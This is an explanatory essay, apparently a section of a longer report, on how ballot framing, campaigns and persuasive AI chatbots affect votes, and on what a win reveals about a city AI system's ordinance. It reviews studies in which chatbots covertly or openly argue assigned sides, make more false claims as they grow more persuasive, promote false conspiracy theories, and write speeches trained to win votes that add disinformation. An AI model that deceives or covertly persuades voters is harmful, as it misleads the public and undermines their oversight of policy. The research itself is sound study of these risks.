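- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of people. That pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman added up the pairs for another 86 people, all of them chose the better one. Voters who face several measures on one ballot may make the same mistake if they judge each measure alone. A proposer can therefore change the result, without changing the plan, by choosing whether to present it as one ordinance or two.

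### Hearing the other description

People in these experiments usually see only one description, whereas voters in a contested campaign hear from both sides. James Druckman (2004), in *Political Preference Formation*, gave people the disease problem and others like it under more realistic conditions. Some read one version and then the opposite one. Others discussed the problem in small groups, where either everyone had read the same version or half had read each. The framing effect largely disappeared among people who encountered the opposing version, whether on paper or in a mixed group. It persisted more in groups where everyone had read the same version.

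This matters in a city where most residents get their information from one chatbot, because neighbours who have all read the same description of a policy can discuss it at length without anyone mentioning the other description.

Opposing arguments don't always cancel out, however. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, tested arguments about urban growth and about whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. How strong people found an argument mattered more than how often they heard it. Competition changed the influence of framing but didn't remove it, and a strong argument still moved opinion when people also heard a weak one against it. "Strong" here means convincing to people, which is not the same as sound. If the AI system writes a compelling leaflet and the residents' group answers with a clumsy one, the AI system still has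 the advantage, even though voters have heard from both sides.

The timing of messages also affects opinion. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman presented opposing messages days or weeks apart. Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded, but people who had thought carefully about the first message tended to stick with it. A leaflet that arrives the day before a vote may therefore face less effective opposition than one that arrives a month earlier.

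### The words on the ballot

Every voter sees the ballot text, even those who ignored the campaign. In an experiment by Hastings and Cann, described by The Journalist's Resource, people voted on the same measure under one of two titles. About 39% voted yes under "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry", and slightly more than 50% under "Protect Marriage". In *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, Barber, Gordon and colleagues tested five policies affecting minority rights, using wordings that drew on people's preference for leaving things as they are. Wording changed the yes vote by 5 to 8 percentage points and affected the least informed people most.

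Craig Burnett and a co-author ran a larger test in 2010, with about 6,100 people from across the United States. Burnett explains in The Daily Signal's *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast* that they picked two issues on which most voters should have been hard to persuade, a ban on same-sex marriage and public funding for abortion. The wording still made a significant difference, but its effect was much smaller among participants who also learned which well-known interest groups supported or opposed each measure.

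Endorsements seem to help because they let people judge a measure by who supports it rather than by its title, but they don't necessarily make the vote more accurate. A resident who follows the cyclists' association relies on its judgment instead of the title writer's, and a win is then stronger evidence of which groups backed the ordinance. This is an improvement only if those groups' understanding of the ordinance is more accurate than its author's description.

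Giving voters access to the full text of a measure doesn't mean they will read it. In a smaller follow-up in 2012, Burnett and his co-author put a clearly visible link to the full text directly below the summary, and only 6% of people clicked it. A city that publishes an AI's whole ordinance online lets residents check it, but should expect most of them to vote based on the summary.

A summary written by officials may not be neutral either. Before a Pennsylvania vote on emergency powers, Republican officials complained that the state's wording was biased. The pollster Berwood Yost gave some people the official question and others a version in everyday language, and the official question got less support. The wording affected support, but this doesn't show that the everyday version was neutral.

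All of these are surveys, in which people know that their answers change nothing. Burnett told the Daily Signal that nobody can know for certain whether wording changed a real result, because nobody can run an election twice. Something close to this happened in California in 2010, when courts ordered changes to the wording of two state propositions, one about tax revenues and the other about overturning the state's global-warming law, but Fresno County printed the old text. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* uses the difference to study framing, and concludes that campaigns can reduce its effect. This evidence comes from real votes, but it is less clean than a survey experiment because Fresno was not chosen at random.

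### Policies whose harms are indirect

A bad policy can also win a vote when it is described fairly. Suppose a city votes on whether to widen a congested road. Residents vote yes because they correctly work out that today's traffic would move faster on a wider road, but they fail to predict that the faster road will attract more drivers until the queues come back. By then the city has spent the money.

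*The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2018) reports a laboratory study of this mistake. Subjects voted on the rules of a game they would play. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both act selfishly. A policy can change the payoffs so that cooperating becomes the better choice. The payoffs below show how such a policy can look harmful to a voter and still help her.

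| One player's earnings | Other player cooperates | Other player is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| No tax, cooperate | 9 | 3 |
| No tax, be selfish | 11 | 5 |
| With tax, cooperate | 8 | 2 |
| With tax, be selfish | 7 | 1 |

The tax takes 1 from a player who cooperates and 4 from one who is selfish, so if nobody changed their behaviour, everybody would be worse off. But without the tax, both players do best by being selfish, and each earns 5. With it, both do best by cooperating, and each earns 8.

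Whether a voter sees this depends on what she expects the other player to do. If she thinks the tax will raise the chance that the other player cooperates from 20% to 60%, she expects to earn 6.2 without the tax and 5.6 with it. She therefore votes no, even though she expects a large change in behaviour. In this game she will support the tax only if she expects it to raise that chance by more than 50 percentage points.

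Dal Bó and colleagues found that a majority of subjects voted against policies that had direct costs but would have helped them out of such dilemmas. Subjects also supported policies that had direct benefits but created a dilemma and left them worse off. In the table, that would mean voting to abolish the tax, which looks like a gain of 1 but ends as a loss of 3. Subjects systematically underestimated how much a new policy would change other people's behaviour, and the researchers showed that this mistake helped cause the bad votes.

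Unlike the framing experiments, this one has an independent standard, because the money people earn shows which policy was better for them. It can therefore show voters choosing badly, not just inconsistently. The vote shares would probably be different in a city, where residents may have seen earlier roads fill up with traffic and opponents can point this out. But voters can make this mistake without anyone persuading them, and that affects what an observer can learn from a win.

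Suppose voters in a city approve 90% of policies with a direct benefit and 20% of policies with a direct cost. If 70% of good policies and 40% of bad ones have a direct benefit, and the rest have a direct cost, good policies win 69% of the time and bad ones 48%. A win then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. If an AI system learns from past votes to propose only policies with direct benefits, then even with accurate, plainly worded leaflets, good and bad proposals both win 90% of the time and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.

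Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, show that a proposer can design a reform so that it loses fewer votes to this mistake. Their participants voted on whether to replace an inefficient status quo with a reform that would raise welfare. A tax similar to the one above won only 27.5% support. Adding what they call priority incentives raised support to 41.7%, and a policy that used only these incentives got 70%. Most of the gain came from participants with biased beliefs.

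These incentives appeal to biased voters because they pay out in situations that those voters expect but that won't arise once everyone has adjusted to the reform. In the game above, a simple incentive of this kind would guarantee 6 instead of 2 to anyone who cooperates while the other player is selfish. The voter who expects only 60% cooperation would then expect to earn 7.2 and would vote yes. If the tax works, both players cooperate and nobody collects the guarantee.

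This is encouraging for people who design good policies, but it makes the vote harder for an observer to interpret. The reform went from a heavy defeat to a clear win even though the biased voters still misjudged what others would do. A system trained on votes could learn to attach similar guarantees to bad policies, and a resident who checked the text would find a real promise that never has to be paid out.

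### Campaigns in the field

Wording can move a survey by 12 points, but real campaigns seem to have much less effect on general elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 40 field experiments, in which campaigns contacted some randomly chosen voters and not others, and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election is zero.

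The ballot in a general election usually shows each candidate's party, and most voters already know which party they prefer, so one more phone call adds little. The estimate is also for one more contact when both sides are already campaigning, so it doesn't mean that a side could do just as well without campaigning.

Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions within general elections. Contact could work when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. It also had an effect when campaigns contacted people long before election day and measured the result immediately, but that effect tended to fade. In a brief on the same research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how Working America used early experiments to find persuadable groups. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than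 targeting without the experiments.

Campaign contact did change votes in primaries and ballot measures, which are the exceptions that matter most here. Party labels don't separate the candidates in a primary, and a ballot measure often has no party label. The speed limit vote is of this kind, so an average effect of zero in presidential and congressional races is little reason to think the city's leaflet had no effect, particularly if residents had no strong views about speed limits beforehand.

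Experiments like these can help an observer estimate how much a favourable description weakens a win as evidence that a policy is good. In a hypothetical example, good ordinances average 55% support under neutral wording and bad ones average 45%, with support in each group normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. The proposer's favourable description then adds the same number of points to every ordinance's support. If an ordinance is equally likely to be good or bad before the vote, a win changes those odds as follows:

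| Points added by the description | Good ordinances win | Bad ordinances win | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a good ordinance after a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 2.2 | 69% |
| 2 | 76% | 38% | 2.0 | 66% |
| 6 | 86% | 54% | 1.6 | 62% |
| 12 | 96% | 76% | 1.3 | 56% |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for wording alone. Hastings and Cann found a 12-point difference between two slanted titles, and the result for a neutral title would presumably fall between them. Endorsements and an active opposition should shrink the effect further. But the experiments on ballot wording changed only a few words, while the city's system also writes the leaflet and answers residents' questions.

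An observer who had an estimate of the boost could subtract it from the 58%. A boost of 6 points would leave the speed limit with a majority of 52%, and a boost of 12 would leave it with 46%. Subtracting the boost would not correct for the mistake participants made in Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment, because residents who misjudge how drivers will respond to a policy would also misjudge it under neutral wording. To find that error, the observer would have to ask residents what they expect other people to do and compare their answers with what happened where a similar policy took effect.

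## Experiments on people: AI that argues for an assigned side

Unlike a ballot title, the city's system can hold a conversation with a resident and answer each objection. Researchers have measured how such conversations affect people's opinions. In most of these experiments, they tell the AI which side to argue, and it argues that side whether or not it would have judged the policy good, so any shift in opinion it causes does not depend on its judgement of the policy.

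Unlike in these experiments, observers of the speed-limit vote cannot separate the system's judgement from its persuasiveness, because the system chose the ordinance it argued for. But if a similar system can win support for any position researchers assign it, it could probably win support for a bad ordinance too, though how much would depend on whether bad policies are harder to defend.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

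*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies. The study included 76,977 British adults. In each conversation, one of 19 language models argued for one of 707 political positions, which were balanced between left and right. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across conditions, they ended 9.4 points closer to the AI's side than a control group that had no such conversation. Among people who had disagreed at first, the difference was 15.2 points.

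Talking to the AI persuaded people more than reading what it wrote. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's views 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them about 9. By these figures, the city's chatbot would be more persuasive than its leaflet, at least for the residents who use it.

The researchers also compared ways of making the AI more persuasive and checked 466,769 of its factual claims. In the table below, "post-training" means the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text.

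| Method | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training by the developer (two versions of GPT-4o) | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Picking the replies that a reward model predicts will persuade best (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Telling the AI to supply facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 | Up when post-training was the same, mixed among leading models |
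| Tailoring arguments to the person | +0.4 | Not given |
| Imitating earlier successful conversations | +0.3 (within chance) | +4.9 |

Supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. Recasting an argument to suit a person's moral values was less persuasive than simply telling the AI to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

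They rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the methods that added most to persuasion usually made the claims less accurate. With the most persuasive combination of methods, the AI moved people 15.9 points, or 26.1 points if they had disagreed at first. In those conversations, 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion, because when the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." The AI may make more false claims because it runs out of accurate ones when it tries to fit more than 20 into nine minutes.

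The reward model matters most for a system trained on votes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained it to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, then generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This resembles the city's choice among 1,000 packages, except that the policy stays the same, so any gain from selection is a gain in persuasion. The method raised the persuasive effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, matching one version of GPT-4o, so a campaign would not need a leading company's model to do this.

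### Candidates and a ballot measure

Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during election campaigns. Before the 2024 presidential election, they recruited 2,306 Americans and randomly matched each with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 or 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). That is more than political advertising usually achieves, and about a third of the gain remained a month later.

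Opponents moved further. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that Trump supporters shifted almost 4 points towards Harris, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points during their countries' 2025 campaigns. The researchers had instructed every chatbot to stick to facts, but the ones supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

The largest effect was on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, which about 500 people discussed with a chatbot, according to Scientific American. Vargiu and Nai put the shift at 10 points or more on the same 100-point scale. Kalla and Broockman had found a similar contrast between ballot measures and general elections in human campaigns. The speed limit is again closer to the ballot measure than to a general election.

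### AI against expert debaters

Human campaigners also argue for their own side, so an AI matters to an observer mainly if it is more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders on ten British policy questions. The strongest human team was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the questions, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more.

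The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any moment in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points, writing 294 words per reply in under a second. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, about 50 words every minute and a half, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points. The limits cut the checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

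The AI's lead therefore seems to come from how much it can write, which is unrelated to whether the policy is good. A residents' group whose volunteers type their answers would face the same disadvantage whether the ordinance they opposed was good or bad. That disadvantage could decide a vote. Among participants who had opposed a position at first, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

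A city could limit the length and speed of its chatbot's answers. In these experiments, that would have reduced the chatbot's persuasiveness to that of a coached debater, who still moved opinion by nearly 10 points.

### One open conversation and eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all of these studies, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, wanted to know what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they divided 3,160 of these voters at random into three groups:

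- For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the person's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. It did so for eight weeks, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- A second group used the ordinary chatbot throughout.
- A third group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation at the end in which an AI openly argued against their view.

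The researchers asked everyone whether they supported a payment of $1,500 a month and treated the answers as votes on a hypothetical ballot proposal, counting neutral answers as votes against. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved the vote by about 1 percentage point in the direction the chatbot argued, too little to distinguish from chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

In the open conversation, the AI argued against basic income with people who had supported it, and they became less favourable by 0.42 standard deviations on a three-question scale. It argued for basic income with people who had opposed it, and they became more favourable by 0.22 standard deviations. The policy was the same for both groups, but the AI's instructions differed. If the researchers had told the AI to argue the same side with everyone, support would presumably have moved towards that side,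 so whoever wrote the instruction could have decided the result of a close vote.

Hidden persuasion failed partly because it rarely happened. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the chatbot argued openly. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings saw more of the arguments but changed their minds no more than anyone else. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

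This makes it less worrying that a company might secretly instruct its general-purpose chatbot to favour an ordinance. It also suggests that the coordinated private messages in Heese and Lauermann's model would be hard to deliver through a chatbot that people mostly ask about other things. The city's own chatbot is different, because a resident who asks it about the speed limit has already started the open conversation.

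The bell-curve example from the wording experiments illustrates how this could affect the vote's value as evidence. In that example, good ordinances average 55% support under a neutral description, and bad ones average 45%. Suppose some initially opposed residents talk to the chatbot and become 21 percentage points more likely to vote yes.

| Share of all voters who start out opposed and talk to the chatbot | Good ordinances win | Bad ordinances win | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a good ordinance after a win |
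|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69% | 31% | 2.2 | 69% |
| 10% | 76% | 39% | 2.0 | 66% |
| 20% | 82% | 47% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 40% | 91% | 63% | 1.4 | 59% |

The figure of 21 points may be too high for this purpose because it combines supporters and opponents of basic income, and the opponents moved only about half as far. The table also assumes that the chatbot is equally convincing about good and bad ordinances.

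### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

To test that assumption, researchers need questions on which one side is known to be wrong. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used conspiracy theories in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of 3,996 Americans named a theory they were unsure about, such as the claim that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft. An AI then argued for or against the theory. The researchers checked the theories and found that 91% were false.

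Belief in the theory, on a scale from 0 to 100, moved towards the AI's side by these amounts:

| AI system | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

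Except in the third row, the AI was allowed to lie, and on average it promoted false theories about as well as it refuted them. People who heard GPT-4o argue for a theory rated its arguments as stronger and reported learning more than people who heard it argue against one.

Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. With the first system in the table, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Participants in the last experiment also wrote a mock social media post before and after their conversation. Those who heard a theory refuted became much less willing to post in its favour, while those who heard it defended became only slightly more willing, even where the two groups' private beliefs had shifted about equally. A secret ballot is closer to private belief than to a public post, so this second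 advantage may not carry over to a vote.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made the largest difference. In about 15% of the conversations where it was assigned to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory as it laid out the facts. Even when it did promote the theory, it was much less convincing than without the instruction. A newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories even without this instruction, and people assigned to hear its case for a theory ended up believing it 14 points less.

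In the bell-curve example, a persuader who adds 12 points to every ordinance's vote share reduces the likelihood ratio of a win to about 1.3. One who adds 11 points to good ordinances and 4.6 to bad ones reduces it only to about 2.0, close to the 2.2 of a neutral description. If the boost to bad ordinances fell below about 3 points, a win would be better evidence than it is when nobody campaigns. These figures are rough because they treat points of belief as points of vote share. But they suggest that an observer should care more about whether the system has to tell the truth than about how persuasive it is.

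Accurate claims can still mislead. After the instruction, GPT-4o could still promote false theories, though less effectively, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. The city's chatbot might correctly say that injuries on one street fell by 40% after the limit changed, but not mention that the street got a new crossing in the same month. Unlike a conspiracy theory, the weaker side of a policy debate usually has some real evidence, so avoiding lies would probably weaken a system's defense of a mediocre ordinance less than its defense of a conspiracy theory.

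### Telling people that an AI wrote it

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested whether a message persuades people less when they are told that AI wrote it. In the experiment, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the labels.

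Other experiments had similar results. Participants in the study by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them. In the study by Velez and colleagues, people rated the open conversation as far more biased and more obviously persuasive than a control conversation about autumn, but it still moved the hypothetical vote by 21 points.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, the judge knows that the prosecutor wants a conviction and how he chose his tests. A label that only names the author omits this kind of information, and "An expert AI model wrote this" might even sound like a recommendation. Residents might react differently to a label explaining that the developer rewards the system whenever they vote yes, but this experiment did not try such a label.

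### Whether more facts improve judgement

A defender of the city's chatbot could reply that facts ought to persuade voters. If people ignored flattery and changed their minds when they heard facts, a win after such conversations might be better evidence that the policy is good than a win after a campaign of slogans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that ordinary political advocacy is often selective or misleading too, so the fair comparison is with whatever the AI replaces. In their experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, but others were far less accurate.

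The experiment on basic income could also support this reply. Each participant heard the best case against their own view, and both groups moved closer to the middle, perhaps because both had been too confident.

But the same research gives reasons to doubt that people were learning in a useful sense. In the debaters study, listeners were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Listeners' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. The total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. So if residents say the chatbot taught them a great deal about road safety, that is little evidence that it did.

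The reply is strongest if the facts are true and each voter hears the facts chosen by both sides. A ballot chatbot that argues only for its own ordinance doesn't give any voter both sides, and residents who already agree with it would never hear the opposing case. Except for the study of conspiracy theories, these experiments measured how far opinions moved, not whether they moved closer to a right answer. Until someone measures that for policies, the claim that such conversations make voters wiser remains a plausible guess.

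### Time, opponents and choice

Most of the persuasion fades. In the 2025 study, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues resurveyed their participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. It is not known how long the 21-point shift on basic income lasted, because the researchers cancelled their second survey after seeing how little the hidden persuasion had done. A conversation in the last week of a campaign could therefore decide the vote on the speed limit but have little effect on opinion a year later. That would help an observer who waits for a second vote on whether to keep the limit, provided the system does not hold new conversations first.

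No rival campaign answered the AI in these experiments while it was trying to persuade the same person. The closest comparison is the correction that Costello and colleagues gave to people who had heard an AI promote a conspiracy theory. Belief rose by 13.6 points after the first conversation, then fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level, after a second one that rebutted the false claims. But people who saw the correction also learned that the first AI had misled them, and an opponent of the speed limit could not expect the city's chatbot to admit that.

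Stating an opinion in a survey requires no commitment, so researchers have also studied actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an experiment with 14,779 British adults, found that conversations with an AI made people more willing to sign real petitions and give money.

The eight causes in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* all involved a signature or a donation, and neither is quite like a vote. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues write of this work that the conversations that change opinions most are not always the ones that get people to act, and that arguments full of facts have less effect on political action than on attitudes. A 10-point shift in a survey therefore may not mean a 10-point shift in votes.

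The largest uncertainty is how many voters would have such a conversation. The participants were paid volunteers, and few people raise the subject outside experiments. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. They expect people who raise politics to be unusually engaged and hard to persuade. That may be less true for an unfamiliar local ordinance, since a resident may ask the chatbot about it because she has no opinion yet. If the city printed a link to the chatbot on every ballot, a much larger share of voters might use it, and most of them would be about to vote.

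## Experiments on AI: systems trained to win votes or approval

In most of those experiments, researchers told a chatbot which side to argue. Other researchers have trained systems to win approval and then looked at what the systems learned. The results depend heavily on what training could change. Some of these systems could win approval only by improving a policy and others only by rewriting a speech, whereas the city's system can do both.

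### A rule that people tried before voting

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to design a policy that people would vote for. The policy was a rule for sharing money in an online game. In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins each. Everyone privately decides how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and the rule divides it among the four players.

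Three standard rules served as rivals. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share, the libertarian rule pays people in proportion to how many coins they put in, and the liberal egalitarian rule pays them in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they put in. If the richer player puts in 5 of her 10 coins and the other three each put in all 4 of theirs, the fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

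| Rule | Payout to each poorer player | Payout to the richer player | Richer player's total | Her total if she had put in nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| Libertarian | 6.4 | 8.0 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 7.8 | 3.9 | 8.9 | 10.0 |

The last two columns explain most of what happened when people played. Under equal shares, a player earns more by keeping their coins and sharing in what the others contribute, and contributions fell from round to round. Under the libertarian rule, contributions rose, but the richer player stayed far ahead. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, only the poorer players learned to contribute more.

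To find a better rule, the team first trained neural networks to imitate the play of earlier participants. In pilot studies, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much the rule had paid them relative to the coins they started with, so the simulated players voted on that basis. Under the team's formula, a player would vote for a rule about 80% of the time if it paid them one round's allowance more in total than the other rule. That was 10 coins for the richer player but only 4 for a player who received 4 a round, so an extra coin raised the chance of a vote more for poorer players. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the rule to win as many simulated votes as possible. The team then tested the rule on new people, added their choices to the data, and repeated the process.

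The simulated players voted based only on payouts, so wording could not have influenced their votes. The system could gain votes only by changing how payouts were divided or by getting players to contribute more, which left more to share.

The AI's rule is close to the liberal egalitarian one but harsher on people who contribute little. It returns almost nothing to a player who puts in less than about half of her coins. Koster and colleagues describe it as a mixture of ideas from across the political spectrum, since it compensates people who start with less and punishes free riders.

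In the final tests, people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, with the order varied between groups. They then voted on which rule to use in a last set of rounds for more money. The screens labeled the two rules referee "A" and referee "B", and nobody argued for either.

| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes cast | Share for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
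| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on simulated players who only maximise their earnings | 736 | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

An earlier version of the paper, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), gives the last figure as 63.3%. The human referees were 61 former players who had about an hour of training and earned £2 for every vote they won. They rewarded poorer players less for contributing generously than the AI's rule did. The liberal egalitarian rule was the hardest for the AI's rule to beat. When starting coins were most unequal, the AI's rule got 47.4% of the vote against it, which is too close to 50% to tell which rule voters preferred.

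The winning rule also did fairly well by an independent standard. Koster and colleagues report that it struck a favourable balance between the group's total earnings and equality. Groups earned significantly more in total under it than under the rule trained on earnings-maximising players. The latter paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who make up three quarters of the electorate, so it looked sure to win the vote. But the richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the poorer players.

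In this game, a win was decent evidence that a rule worked, but only by a standard that includes how the money is shared. Someone who cared only about total earnings could not use the votes to rank the rules, because players voted based on their own payouts. The conditions were also favorable, since all the effects arrived within half an hour and fell only on the four people who voted. An equivalent test of the speed limit would have a city try the old and new limits in random order, tell residents only that they were "A" and "B", and let everyone affected vote, including people who drive in from elsewhere.

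### Successors and their limits

Simulated voters can behave differently from real ones. *Deep mechanism design*, a review by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), describes this difficulty as a paradox, because a designer needs good models of people to find a good rule but can't model how people respond to that rule until they have played under it. A later method called HCMD-zero addresses this gradually, starting with a random rule. It collects votes from real players, uses them to train simulated players, improves the rule, and then returns to real players. After about seven cycles, its rule was more popular than strong alternatives that people had designed. Researchers using this method also don't have to guess beforehand what a good rule might look like.

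Tacchetti and colleagues point out that people who know their votes will train the system may vote to steer it. This would matter more in a city than in a game. For example, a taxi firm with a few employees on the city's panel could have them reject every draft that slowed taxis, including drafts they privately thought were good. A simulation trained on their votes would then be wrong about which drafts they thought were good.

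The same review describes the AI Economist, a system that did not seek votes. It set taxes in a simulated economy to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. It chose tax rates above 50% at every income level and up to 80% for people on lower incomes, a plan that Tacchetti and colleagues think voters would be unlikely to accept. The plan was good by the system's own formula, but only for simulated workers, who may not behave like real ones. If the plan lost a referendum, the cause could be a fault in the formula or the simulation, or voters' dislike of a policy that would have worked.

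### Speeches trained on simulated voters

In Democratic AI, training could change the policy, but there was no pitch for it to change. El and Zou (2025) studied nearly the reverse in *Moloch's Bargain*. They gave a language model the biography of a real candidate for the US Congress and asked for a one-paragraph campaign speech that was compelling but faithful to the biography. The candidate stayed the same, so any votes that training added came from persuasion.

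El and Zou trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to write speeches for candidates. Each model wrote two speeches per candidate, and 20 simulated voters chose between them. With the simpler of two training methods, the model then learned to imitate the speech that most voters preferred. With the other, which El and Zou call text feedback, it also learned to predict the reasons voters gave. They tested both models on 1,024 new candidates.

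The abstract reports that a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, but the full results show that the two figures come from different models.

| Model and training method | Gain in votes against the untrained model | Speeches flagged for disinformation | Speeches flagged for populism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, imitation | +2.4 points | 5.7% → 7.0% | 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
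| Llama, imitation | +4.2 | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Llama, text feedback | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |

The model with the 22.3% rise in disinformation gained only 2.4 points. That rise is relative and amounts to about 13 more flagged speeches out of 1,024. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that size, although all four comparisons went the same way.

The study counted a speech as disinformation only if another language model, GPT-4o, found numbers in it that were not in the biography. This check would miss an invented military career if the speech made up no figures, and it would flag a correct figure for Tennessee's population if the biography didn't include it. Human reviewers agreed with 18 of the 20 verdicts they checked. To measure populism, GPT-4o looked for charged phrases such as "take back", which may be unpleasant but are not necessarily false.

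A bigger problem is that a single model, GPT-4o mini, played all the voters, using short character biographies. The sample characters include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Training again won votes. On average, populist language rose by about a fifth, but disinformation did not rise. The safer conclusion is that training on these voters made speeches more strident, but whether it made them less truthful depended on how the voters were described.

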